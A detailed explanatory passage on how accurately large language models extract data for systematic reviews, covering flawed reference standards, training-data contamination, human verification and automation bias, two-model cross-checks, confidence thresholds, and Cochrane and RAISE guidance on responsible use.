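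This last stage did not test a model working alone either. According to the current abstract, two people reviewed every discrepancy, and the meta-analyses used otto-SR's output after this check. The abstract on the project page does not mention the check and concludes that language models can "autonomously conduct and update systematic reviews with superhuman performance". Cao's conference abstract from May 2026, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, also omits the check and keeps the word "superhuman". The comparison on 4,495 data points partly supports that word, at least against the researchers in the test. The 12 updated reviews give it much less support, because they show what otto-SR and human reviewers achieved together.

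The team has an interest in the outcome because it is developing otto-SR as a product. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, describes a company that employs former Stripe engineers, has the geneticist George Church as an adviser and collaborates with Cochrane France. The page's compiler had spoken to the developers but could not assess the tool in July 2025 without access to it, and adds that it was still unreleased in 2026. Outsiders have therefore had little chance to test it on reviews they choose themselves. Cochrane considered otto-SR for the CESAR study. Slides from the National Academies show that it was one of nine shortlisted tools and scored 7 out of 10 for alignment with the RAISE recommendations, one point more than Laser AI, which Cochrane selected on its overall ranking.

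### When the reference standard is wrong

Most tests score models against data that people extracted, and people make many errors. If 10% of those items were wrong, a perfect model would score only 90%. A model that was wrong on 5% of items, independently of the people, would score about 86% (0.95 × 0.90) and appear to make nearly three times as many errors as it did.

To measure how much this matters, Kosuri and colleagues examined all 1,003 discrepancies between the models' answers and the reference standard in 52 of their studies. A model labeled the discrepancies, and an expert in review methods then checked every label.

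| Reason for the discrepancy | Share |
|---|---|
| The reference standard was wrong, blank or wrongly marked "not reported" | 27% |
| The reviewers had followed an unstated convention, such as calculating an SD or reading a graph | 24% |
| The model attached a number to the wrong group, time point, table or total | 16% |
| The model missed a value or a whole row | 14% |
| The definition allowed two reasonable answers | 11% |
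| The answers differed only in form | 6% |
| Unclear | 2% |

Only 30% of the discrepancies were the models' errors. If that share held everywhere, a model that disagreed with the reference standard on 15% of items would be wrong on about 5%. The share may not hold, because in three of the four sets of studies, Kosuri and colleagues deliberately examined the studies that covered the lowest-scoring items. They also stood to benefit from a favourable result for their own software, and members of the team had helped write four of the six reviews that supplied the data.

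From the review team's point of view, the discrepancies in the second row, a quarter of the total, were work that the models had left undone. The software was under instructions not to infer anything, so leaving an SD uncalculated was arguably not a mistake, but the review still needs that SD.

More than half of the models' errors were real numbers attached to the wrong group or time point, and the rest were omissions. The misplaced numbers are more dangerous because they look normal in the finished table.

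Correcting the reference standard during the test introduces the opposite bias. Oami and colleagues went back to the original articles when they noticed errors in the human data, as careful evaluators should. But people notice such errors mainly where the model's answer differs, so a mistake that the model shares with the human reviewers usually still counts as correct. The corrections therefore often raise the model's score but rarely lower it.

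Using a model as the marker raises a similar concern. Li and colleagues had Gemini mark all three models' answers, including its own, but the answers were not labelled by model. In a sample of 900 fields, its marks agreed with those of human reviewers 96% of the time. In Kosuri and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided about a third of the comparisons. It was also one of the three models being tested, and it had the highest overall score on every set of studies. Its lead was small enough that a slight bias toward its own phrasing could explain the result.

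### Could the models have seen the answers?

The text used to train a language model may include the test articles and the published reviews with their tables of extracted data. The model could then draw an answer partly from its training text instead of finding it in the article. Researchers call this contamination, and it would make a test on well-known trials a poor guide to performance on new ones.

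Kataoka and colleagues argue that contamination was not a problem for GPT-4o because its training data ended in October 2023 and the insomnia review did not appear until January 2024. But most of the trials in the review would have been published earlier, so the training data could have included them. GPT-4o scored 61.6% on the five newer trials, against 72.6% on the main set. Contamination could explain the gap, but so could the researchers' tuning of the prompts on the main set, or chance, given how few newer trials there were.

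Oami and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing the models' performance on open-access articles, which developers can easily collect, with their performance on paywalled articles. If the models had been reproducing answers from their training data, they should have done better on the open-access articles.

| Outcome data with no errors | Open access | Paywalled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 78.6% | 83.6% |
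| ChatGPT-4o | 60.5% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32.9% | 20.1% |

Two of the three models did slightly better on paywalled articles, but with only 36 studies, all of these differences could be due to chance. The result is only mildly reassuring, because a paywalled trial's main results could still be in the training data. They usually appear in the free abstract and often in later reviews.

The scores in Kosuri and colleagues' study may partly depend on whether the reviews were in the models' training data. The models scored highest, up to 0.90, on the antibiotics review, which dates from 2015. They scored lowest, from 0.74 to 0.76, on the oral cancer reviews, which came out in 2026, probably too late to be in the training data. Kosuri and colleagues attribute the difference to the oral cancer forms, which were the most complex. This is probably the main reason, since those forms had 47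 fields and covered diagnostic tests instead of treatments, but the study's design cannot separate the effect of the forms from that of the training data.

A stricter check would be to change some of the numbers in an article before giving it to the model. If the model returned the original numbers, they would have to come from its training data.

### How old is the evidence?

Developers replace models much faster than researchers publish studies of extraction. Oami and colleagues began running their models in May 2024 and published their article in April 2026. Checking the answers took up most of those 23 months. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) came out 19 months after its tests ended in February 2025. *From API to Action* (Young, Fonseca and Poston, 2026), published in July 2026, compared four models from 2025, including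 Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence for Data Extraction in Systematic Literature Reviews*, Mishra, Vats and Wang searched three databases in May 2026 for studies published since January 2025. Of 537 records, only seven studies met their criteria. One reported 98.2% precision and 96.6% recall, while accuracy on some regulatory and clinical trial tasks was between 37.0% and 66.7%. An average of these figures would mean very little, because they come from different models, documents and data elements.

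Preprints appear more quickly. Kosuri and colleagues published theirs in September 2026 using models from earlier that year, but those models are no longer their developers' best. Of the tests described so far, only Xie and colleagues' MetaRigor study used a model from OpenAI's GPT-6 series.

The low scores of 2024 therefore probably understate what current models can do. On the same five trials, with the same prompts, o3 extracted data more accurately than GPT-4o. But newer models don't always do better. The systems in Xie and colleagues' study left out more results with GPT-6.1 Terra than with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A team that switches to a newer model mid-review could lose data without any warning from the software.

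## Which checks catch a model's errors?

The better systems get about 70% to 87% of outcome numbers right on their own, so the quality of the finished table depends on how well the checks catch errors. A person can compare each answer with the article, a second model can extract the same data, or a program can look for inconsistent numbers. Researchers know the most about human checking.

### A person verifies the model's work

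Gartlehner and colleagues ran the largest comparison inside six ongoing reviews, on topics such as hospital infections, bereavement care and nerve blocks after heart and chest surgery. For each of 63 studies, people extracted the data in the traditional way. Separately, Claude extracted the same data and a person verified the result. The comparison used three versions of Claude (2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet) and produced 9,341 data elements.

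| | AI-assisted | Human-only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (95% confidence interval) | 91.0% (90.4% to 91.6%) | 89.0% (88.3% to 89.6%) |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Major errors | 2.5% (2.2% to 2.8%) | 2.7% (2.4% to 3.1%) |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

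The reference standard began as the human-only data. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced which answer compared the two tables. Where the answers differed in substance, on 22.8% of the data elements, the adjudicators checked the articles and corrected any errors in the human data. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, calls the result "enhanced human data extraction". The two error rates, 9.0% and 11.0%, add up to 20.0%, so on at least 2.8% of the data elements the methods disagreed but the adjudicators found neither wrong.

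The adjudicators did not check answers that both methods agreed on, so both methods look more accurate than they were. This has little effect on the difference in accuracy between them, because a shared error would have counted equally against each.

Gartlehner describes the AI-assisted method as "replacing one human", which implies that the traditional method it was compared with used at least two people. The slides do not specify whether the second person extracted everything again or only checked the first person's table. The study therefore doesn't establish that AI assistance matches double extraction, though in trials with human extractors, double extraction was only slightly more accurate than having a second person check the first person's work.

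The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the data elements were independent. More than a third of the elements (3,265) came from seven studies in one review, and errors tend to cluster within studies. The journal version's claim that AI assistance may be a "viable, more efficient alternative" fits the evidence better than the preprint's conclusion that a language model "can improve accuracy".

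AI assistance saved a median of 41 minutes per study. It was faster in five reviews but slower in the review of nerve blocks, where it took 85 minutes instead of 60. Gartlehner and colleagues had trouble tracking time consistently. In the smaller test reported in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, extraction with the customised ChatGPT took less than 14 minutes per study, including human review, which was 22 minutes less than extraction by people.

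Gartlehner and colleagues found major errors in 2.5% of data elements extracted with AI assistance. That is about 234 errors, or nearly four per study, compared with about 252 for the human-only method. This supports the claim that AI-assisted tables contain about as many serious errors as human ones. Gartlehner and colleagues did not compare pooled results, and their data do not show how many of the errors would have changed a conclusion or whether one method's errors were more often in the same direction. CESAR, Cochrane's study of AI tools, is meant to show how such errors affect meta-analyses.

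The study's accuracy figures are for finished tables, so they don't show how many of Claude's mistakes the verifiers caught. The fabricated data are a bad sign, because values that appear nowhere in the article should be easy to reject. About 75 such values remained in the AI-assisted tables after a person's check, compared with about 47 in the human-only tables.

### Automation bias

People often accept a machine's answer too readily, a tendency called automation bias. A verifier who has seen 30 correct answers in a row may only glance at the next one.

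The experiment closest to a verifier's task comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. Each person judged 15 answers, such as the study's location or main finding, of which on average 30% were deliberately wrong. A third of the participants could consult the whole article, another third saw three paragraphs that a search program had picked as closest to the answer, and the rest saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

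| What participants saw | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 19% | 16% |
| A model's explanation | 25 | 60% | 2% |

The last two columns follow from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report. Overall accuracy was between 81% and 86% in all three groups, with no significant difference, because people who read explanations made up for the errors they missed by rejecting hardly any correct answers. In a systematic review, missing an error is worse than rejecting a correct answer, because a rejected correct number takes a few minutes to recheck, while an accepted wrong one goes into the meta-analysis.

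Participants who read explanations were no more confident in their judgements than those who read paragraphs or articles, and they rated what they read as no more trustworthy. But they placed more trust in the AI that had produced the answers. The explanations made the most difference on answers that summarised several facts.

The 60% is probably higher than a neutral check by a second model would produce, because the researchers told the model to justify the answer it was given, although it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. The figure is a better guide to software that shows a model's own reasoning beside its answer. The participants were also paid volunteers with no stake in the data, and trained reviewers should do better. On the other hand, nearly a third of the answers were wrong, and reviewers who see an error only once in 20 answers may find it harder to stay alert.

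People who miss some of a model's errors can still do better with its help than without it, as long as the model leaves them fewer errors to catch. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), research coordinators extracted information from clinical trial protocols faster with AI assistance, and their answers were more accurate and complete by about half a standard deviation. This is consistent with Gartlehner and colleagues' results, but trial protocols contain plans, so the study didn't test the extraction of outcome numbers.

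### Why omissions get through

Missed data made up more than half of the errors in Gartlehner and colleagues' AI-assisted tables. These errors are harder to catch than wrong values because the verifier has nothing to look up. If a model enters a wrong number, the verifier can search the article for it and see what it refers to. If the model enters "not reported", the verifier has to read the article, the supplement and perhaps a second report of the same trial to be sure. That is nearly as much work as extracting the number, so it is tempting to accept the model's entry.

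A model can omit a result without leaving a blank in the table. If a trial reports deaths at three months and at one year, and the model returns only the three-month row, the table looks complete.

Irons and colleagues did not test this, because every question in their experiment had an answer in the article. They cite an earlier study in which people who worked from retrieved passages were faster than those who searched the full text, but missed more of the important information. A verifier who reads only the passages the software displays has the same disadvantage.

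If a team asks the model to try again, a person should check both the values it adds and the cells it leaves empty, because GPT-4o wrongly filled in many blanks on Kataoka and colleagues' insomnia trials.

### Can a model check itself?

Researchers in Canada plan to test this as part of a comparison using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their protocol, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, covers 100 randomised trials in children. On one team, a person will extract the data, and on the other, a person will prompt Claude to extract them. A second person on each team will verify the data. Each trial has 70 data elements, but 26 depend on others (a wrong choice of primary outcome makes its result wrong too), so the researchers will count only the other 44, or 4,400 across all trials. To keep the adjudicator blind, the verifier will delete phrases that reveal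 that a model extracted the data, such as an apology for not finding a mean.

The researchers will then give Claude some of its own extractions, including correct answers and errors of different severity, and ask it to check them against the article. If it misses the errors, they will tell it which data elements to correct and see whether it can. They will count correct, incorrect and missed corrections. Incorrect corrections matter because a model that changes correct data could make the table less accurate.

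This design may underestimate how well Claude finds its own errors. The researchers will identify errors from the data elements on which the two teams' verified tables disagree, so they may leave out mistakes that Claude's human verifier has already fixed, which are probably the easiest to find.

Some newer systems already include a step of this kind. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) reports that when a model extracted results from a lung cancer trial in a single attempt, 8 of 12 subgroup rows contained at least one error and two more were missing. The system it describes therefore has an agent propose values and then reread the PDF to correct them. In *ReviewPilot* (2026), checks against the source corrected three field values across the test reviews, including numbers of participants. These corrections show that such checks can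 find errors, but judging how well they work would also require knowing how many errors they missed.

### When two models agree

Another way to avoid checking everything is to have two models extract the same data and show people only the disagreements. *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* (Khan et al., 2025) tested this with GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The data came from a review of ten cancer trials that is updated as new results appear. In the test set of 17 publications, each model gave 391 answers.

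| | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Models agreed | 342 (87%) | 94% |
| Models disagreed | 49 (13%) | GPT-4-turbo 41%, Claude 50% |
| Agreed after seeing each other's answers | 25 of the 49 | 76% |

An answer was about twice as likely to be right if both models gave it. But 6% of the 342 agreed answers were wrong, so a person who checked only the disagreements would miss about 20 errors. In some of these cases, both models may have overlooked a value, because two answers of "not reported" count as agreement. A few may be errors in the reference standard.

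For the 49 disagreements, Khan and colleagues showed each model the other's answer and asked for a critique. The models then agreed on 25 more answers, which halved the number left for a person to settle. However, about six of those 25 answers were wrong, and nobody would notice these errors because the models now agreed. A team that skipped this step would have to check 25 more answers and could catch about six more errors. The extra checking seems worthwhile for any number that goes into a meta-analysis.

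The check would have worked much better if the models had made their mistakes independently. GPT-4-turbo got about 49 of the 391 answers wrong and Claude about 45, and they gave the same wrong answer about 20 times. With independent errors, both would have been wrong on about six answers, and not always in the same way.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro to extract data from eight studies of children and teenagers who had a second operation on a torn knee ligament. Each study had 48 fields, 384 in total.

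| | Fields |
|---|---|
| Both fully correct | 315 (82.0%) |
| One fully correct, the other partly correct or wrong | 24 (6.3%) |
| Both partly correct | 28 (7.3%) |
| Both wrong | 15 (3.9%) |
| One partly correct, the other wrong | 2 (0.5%) |

GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 fields and Gemini on 21. Both were wrong on 15 of the same fields, whereas independent errors would have overlapped on only one or two. Vivekanantha and colleagues don't report whether the two wrong answers were the same, so comparing the models' answers might have exposed some of these errors. It would have missed most of the fields on which both models were partly correct, because their answers there nearly always matched. Those answers were typically incomplete, for example a mean without its range or standard deviation. Vivekanantha and colleagues regard this as a minor omission that a person can easily fill in, but someone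 has to check for it, and a trial can't go into a meta-analysis without some measure of spread.

The paper's abstract reports that at least one model was fully correct on 365 fields (95.1%), but the categories in the table add up to 339 (88.3%). Either figure is what a team could achieve if it always knew which model to believe. The surgeon in training who marked the answers had also verified the reference standard and knew which answers came from the models.

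Shared errors weaken this kind of check. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 data elements wrong, they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, and a person settles every disagreement correctly.

| Errors that both models make | Disagreements to settle | Errors left in the table | Error rate among agreed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (independent errors) | 180 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 45 | 110 | 45 | 5.1% |
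| 80 | 40 | 80 | 8.3% |

Khan and colleagues' models each repeated a little under half of the other's errors, which puts them close to the middle row. The more errors the models share, the less often they disagree. The check then takes less of the person's time and appears to be going well, although it catches fewer errors.

Shared errors are common in other tasks too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. The overlap was larger for more accurate models. Two closely related Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions both got wrong, so a team should at least pair models from different developers. Even that doesn't guarantee different errors, because one pair with no publicly known connection agreed on more than 99%.

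Adding more models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Multiple-choice questions exaggerate this overlap because they offer only a few wrong answers, but a results table also contains a few plausible wrong answers, such as the three-month count next to the six-month count.

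Agreement between models works better as a check on simple items. Courvoisier and colleagues, in *Beyond human gold standards*, had several small open models read abstracts, find the sample size and decide whether the treatment was a drug. Accuracy was above 95% when they accepted only answers with enough agreement and left the rest to people. Combining models helped less with the statistical results in full articles, where most errors are omissions. Li and colleagues found that tailoring the prompt to each systematic review helped more than pooling their three models' answers or having each model review its own work.

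### Quotations from the article

Many tools, including Kosuri and colleagues' EviStreams, show a quotation beside each value. *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines on AI in literature reviews, recommends always asking for a quotation or page reference so that people can trace and verify the value.

The experiment by Irons and colleagues gives some support to this advice. People who saw three paragraphs checked answers faster and accepted fewer wrong ones than people who had the whole article. They also rejected more correct answers, perhaps because the paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm them. However, a search program chose those paragraphs. A quotation that the extracting model chooses to support its own answer may be less useful, since a passage that contradicts the answer could be on another page.

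Even a genuine quotation can come from the wrong row of a table. The verifier therefore has to compare the quotation with both the extracted value and the definition of the data element, and needs to see the table's column headings and footnotes.

### Arithmetic and trial registries

An ordinary program can test whether the extracted numbers are consistent. The number of people who fell can't exceed the number in the group, the groups should add up to the total, and 20% of 30 people should be 6. These tests take almost no computing time and don't depend on another model's output.

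But a swap between groups can pass all of these checks. *Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Home Telemonitoring Interventions* describes a meta-analysis of hospital admissions for heart failure in which the reviewers had reversed the events in the two groups of one trial, leaving the total unchanged. Correcting the error changed the published risk ratio from 0.73 (0.62 to 0.87) to 0.78 (0.65 to 0.93) and raised the I² from 0% to 46%. The error had made the trials appear to agree, so checking for heterogeneity would not have revealed it.

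A better test is to recalculate the trial's result from the extracted numbers and compare it with the result printed in the article. If the groups in Trial B of the exercise review were swapped, the program would calculate a risk ratio of 1.40 instead of the printed 0.71. This test would also catch a standard error entered as a standard deviation (SD). In the earlier example of five trials, the correct numbers for the fifth trial give a difference of −5 with a confidence interval from −8.9 to −1.1. With the wrong SD, the interval is −5.5 to −4.5, which would not match the article.

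Recalculation fails when the article reports no effect estimate, or when the wrong numbers happen to give the right estimate, as the hospital deaths in the SELECT2 stroke trial did. It also fails if the model takes the estimate and the counts from the same wrong row. There is little direct evidence on what share of real extraction errors such tests catch, although they would be easy to run on the errors researchers have already collected.

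Review teams can also check extracted numbers against trial registries. Some registries contain results in a fixed format that attaches each number to a named group and time point, which is information that models tend to lose. A mismatch gives the team a reason to recheck the number, but it doesn't prove that the extraction is wrong, because registries and articles sometimes report different numbers. Xu and colleagues used registries in this way when they rechecked reviews of harms, but their results don't show how many errors the registries alone revealed. In the Canadian protocol, Claude will consult the registry only for certain items that the article omits, and the article takes priority, so that study won't test registries as a check on outcome numbers.

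### The model's own confidence

A model can also rate its confidence in each answer, so that people check only the answers with low ratings. This saves the most time, but it catches errors only if the model gives lower ratings to its wrong answers.

Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues, in *Automated Quality Assurance for LLM-Assisted Evidence Extraction in Systematic Reviews* (2026), found that it often is. They work for Evidence Prime, which makes Laser AI, one of the two tools in CESAR. They used past extraction tasks to set a confidence threshold for each type of field, aiming for 95% accuracy among the answers left unchecked. They then applied the thresholds to 272 new fields.

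| What happened to the answer | Fields | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without a check | 116 | 5 |
| Sent to a person | 154 | About 27 |
| Hidden, for a person to enter by hand | 2 | Not reported |

The 27 is an estimate based on the human effort the researchers reported. It suggests that the confidence scores flagged more than four in five of the model's errors while letting people skip 43% of the checking. By the researchers' own measure, this took a third less effort than checking every field.

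They put the final accuracy at 98.2%, but they assumed that people would correct every error sent to them. If people accepted 26% of the wrong answers, as the participants with whole articles did in Irons and colleagues' experiment, about seven more errors would remain and the final accuracy would be around 96%. The accepted answers also contained only five errors, which is too few for a precise estimate, so the true accuracy of those answers could be anywhere from about 90% to 98%.

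Confidence scores may work less well on other kinds of tasks, because Nowak and colleagues tuned their thresholds on tasks similar to those they tested. The multi-agent system that rereads the PDF flags answers of low or medium confidence, which are typically no more than 10% of the total. If a model gets 15% of outcome numbers wrong, flagging 10% of all outcome numbers can't catch every error.

### Three ways to divide the work

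A person can verify the model's answers, extract the data separately, or settle disagreements between two models.

| Arrangement | What people do | Evidence on accuracy | Errors most likely to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extracts, person verifies | Check every answer | 91.0%, against 89.0% for people only (Gartlehner and colleagues) | Omissions, and plausible answers that the verifier accepts |
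| Person and model extract separately, second person reconciles | Extract everything once and settle disagreements | Only for the model's part, about 89% to 92% | Errors that the person and the model share |
| Two models extract, person adjudicates | Settle disagreements | About 95% if the person is always right (Khan and colleagues) | Errors that the models share |

The 95% figure is not evidence that two models are better than a model and a verifier. It comes from ten trials on one topic and assumes that the adjudicator makes no mistakes. Gartlehner and colleagues measured what real verifiers produced in six reviews, for different data elements.

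Two studies support using a model as the second extractor. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* found precision and recall of about 89% to 92% for ChatGPT and Elicit, and seven invented answers, which made up 4% of the data. It proposes that one person and one AI tool extract the data and a second person reconciles the results. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* (2025), 92.4% of answers were correct or satisfactory and 5.2% were false. False answers were more common when the article did not report the item, and scores were lower for outcome data than for other data. Both studies tested the models' answers but not the finished table.

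This arrangement has advantages that those scores don't measure. The person reads the article before seeing the model's answer, which prevents automation bias at that stage. If the person finds a number that the model missed, the disagreement reveals the omission. A person and a model probably also share fewer errors than two models do, though a confusing table can mislead both. But one person still has to extract everything, so this saves much less time.

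People who see a model's answers before extracting the data themselves could repeat its mistakes. In *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, a recent review, two people extracted the data independently and consulted Claude Sonnet 4.5 only after they had finished. The person who reconciles the answers can still be swayed, however, especially if the software labels one answer as the AI's or displays a persuasive explanation for it.

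No study has yet compared all three arrangements on the same articles. *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* is the protocol of a randomised trial that compares AI assistance with human double extraction, which Cochrane requires for outcome numbers.

A team can measure its own verifiers by planting errors, as Irons and colleagues did. Suppose the team changes 20 correct answers in a model's output, blanking some and swapping the groups in others. The verifier catches 15 of these and also corrects 30 of the model's real errors. If the verifier catches real errors at the same 75% rate, there were about 40 to begin with and about ten are still in the table. This estimate is rough, since with only 20 planted errors the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. It will also be too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot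 than the real ones. Afterward, the team must also remove the planted errors that the verifier missed.

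## Which extraction tasks can be given to a model, and under what conditions?

Cochrane and the other organisations that set standards for systematic reviews let authors extract data with a language model if they can show that doing so won't make the review less reliable. Light checks are reasonable for descriptive facts, such as where a trial took place, but a person should verify every number that goes into a meta-analysis.

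### What the review organisations require

*Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the joint policy of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (which covers social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Under this policy, review authors are responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI and its effect on the findings. They must justify their choice of tool, either by citing published evaluations on similar material or by piloting it in their own review.

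Review authors also have to report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement. Data extraction counts, even if the model only copied bibliographic details, but help with spelling generally doesn't. The report should give the tool's name, version, date of use and purpose, the evidence that it is sound, how the authors verified its output, its limitations and any interest they have in it. Cochrane now has a compulsory section for this, a rule that began on 5 January 2026 for reviews of treatments and other interventions and on 4 May for other types, according to Cochrane's *Author Digest, March 2026* (2026).

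The policy builds on RAISE, the recommendations that Cochrane also used to choose tools for its CESAR study. *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, by Thomas and Hair, describes how more than 30 authors developed the recommendations, starting with an online survey that drew 164 responses. RAISE sets out duties for reviewers and also for developers, who should publish their evaluations and be open about where a tool works badly. Nine of the 13 people who signed the joint policy also wrote RAISE, so the policy is not an independent endorsement of it.

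RAISE distinguishes between verifying a model's output and validating the model. Cochrane explains that in verification, a person typically reads and corrects all of the output. In validation, the team tests the tool within the review and may then use its output if it performs well enough, for instance about as well as people. Thomas and Hair list data extraction as a task that needs validation. According to Flemyng, teams that use language models should either verify the output or validate the model. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a software company's summary of the guidance, calls for both. The disagreement matters because only validation could let a team leave part of the output unchecked.

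The rule is stricter for Cochrane's rapid reviews, which take shortcuts to answer urgent questions. *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2025) tells reviewers not to automate any step fully and to have a person verify all AI output. It does encourage them to use a model as a second check when only one person extracts the data. Rapid reviews accept more risk elsewhere, but they often have just one person on each task, and replacing that person would leave nobody who had read the articles closely.

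### Assessment bodies, and a checklist for choosing a tool

NICE advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. According to Zhao's *Beyond Automation*, NICE said in 2024 that AI should augment people's work instead of replacing it, and that anyone who uses it should be open about how. Companies that want NICE to recommend a drug submit their own systematic reviews, so the people who extract the data may have a stake in the result. Openness about prompts and checks is therefore even more important than in an academic review.

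Staff of assessment bodies have also helped to write the general guidance. Claudia Lenkewitz, an information specialist at Germany's assessment body, IQWiG, helped to write RAISE. *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, by Flemyng and Lenkewitz, teaches reviewers to assess a tool on five points: its purpose, the data used to build and test it, its measured performance, whether the team has the skills to use it, and its licence and documentation. A reviewer would ask, for example, whether the developer records the model version and prompts, and whether the developer is allowed to train models on articles that users upload.

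They advise teams to consider rejecting a tool if nobody can audit its output, its developer doesn't answer questions, or the only evidence for its performance comes from the developer. The last condition would rule out a lot of software. For example, the developers of otto-SR and EviStreams ran the main tests of those systems themselves. Independent researchers have tested general-purpose models such as Claude, but mostly old versions. Nearly every team will end up with the middle verdict, "proceed with mitigations", which Flemyng says currently applies to all tools that use language models.

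### Li and colleagues' three tiers

The official guidance treats data extraction as one task. Li and colleagues, who tested three models on 58 trials, divide it into three tiers by how hard the data are to extract and how much damage an error could do.

| Data | Target recall and precision | Best recall in their test, with its precision | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: study information, such as location and population | 80% and 90% | 84% and 89% | Check answers with low confidence; other checks are optional |
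| Tier 2: risk of bias | 85% and 95% | 78% and 95% | Make the judgement, using passages the model has found |
| Tier 3: statistical results | 90% and 95% | 76% and 95% | Verify the direction of the effect, the comparison group and whether anything is missing |

The order is sensible and fits the general finding that models extract simple facts better than results. Li and colleagues call the first tier "achievable now", but none of their combinations of model and prompt reached both of its targets. They also call basic prompting dependable for these data, although in their results it found only 52% to 75% of the study information. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may well reach the targets.

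The targets are less convincing than the order, because Li and colleagues did not measure how often errors of each type change a conclusion. A recall of 90% for statistical results would still leave out one result in ten. Even if few, these omissions could do harm, because they may not be random. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, a report on a two-year research programme, describes extraction with experts in the loop as almost perfectly accurate, but less complete for studies with several subgroups, a lot of data or non-significant findings.

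Missing non-significant findings would bias a meta-analysis towards showing an effect. In the earlier example of five equally weighted trials, four found no difference and one found a reduction of 5 points, so the pooled reduction was 1.0. If a model overlooked two of the four null results, the pooled reduction would rise to 1.7, even though every number in the table was correct. A team should therefore search the articles especially carefully for missing results when the extracted results all point the same way.

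The type of data is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. In Kosuri and colleagues' study of gum treatment trials, the models scored slightly lower on descriptions of the patients than on outcomes. Li and colleagues put population details in their easiest tier, even though they found them hard to extract because articles often scatter them through the text. A low tier is a better guide to how much an error would matter than to how likely one is.

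### Five data elements from one review

The tiers help with some parts of the invented review of exercise classes but need adjusting for others. Suppose the team also wants to know whether the classes cause serious injuries.

| Data element | Tier | A reasonable division of work |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 1 | The model extracts, and a person checks a sample |
| Average age and earlier falls | 1 | The model extracts, and a person verifies anything the analysis will use |
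| People who fell | 3 | The model extracts, a person verifies every number, and a program recalculates each trial's result |
| Serious injuries | 3 | Two people extract independently, and a model provides a third set of answers |
| Risk of bias in measuring falls | 2 | The model finds the relevant passages, and two people judge |

The setting can't affect the pooled estimate, and a reader who needs it can look it up. With only three trials, the team might as well check all three, but in a review of 200 trials, checking a sample would save a lot of work.

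Errors in baseline data, which describe the participants at the start of a trial, are usually harmless too. But if the team plans to compare trials of people who have fallen before with trials of people who haven't, an error about previous falls would put a trial in the wrong subgroup. The number of people in each group often appears in the same table as their average age, but Li and colleagues rightly put it in the third tier because the risk ratio depends on it.

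Both outcomes are in the third tier, but serious injuries are rare, so missing one or two would change the risk ratio far more than missing one or two falls. Injuries are also easier to miss, because a trial may report them only in a supplement or in a sentence about why people dropped out.

This is why two people need to extract the data on injuries. A model could be the third extractor that Tang and colleagues suggest, at little cost, as long as both people finish before they see its answers.

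Li and colleagues' description of risk-of-bias errors as moderately risky may understate the danger. In the exercise review, the risk-of-bias judgement decides whether the conclusion is that classes "may" or "probably" reduce falls. The otto-SR team reported very close agreement with its reference standard on randomised trials, so a model's suggested rating could be useful. But human reviewers should write down their own ratings before seeing the model's, to avoid automation bias.

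### How a team can test a tool on its own articles

Since a published accuracy figure may not carry over to a new review, a team with enough articles can measure the accuracy itself.

A review team should first develop its prompts on a handful of articles, then freeze the prompts and the model version and test them on different articles. Flemyng and Lenkewitz explain why with an example of two medical students. Kai scored 95% in an exam after seeing a leaked copy of the paper, while Ren scored 68% without cheating, so Kai's score is a worse measure of knowledge than Ren's. Likewise, if the team has adjusted a prompt until it works on ten articles, the prompt's results on those articles are a poor measure of how well it will work on others.

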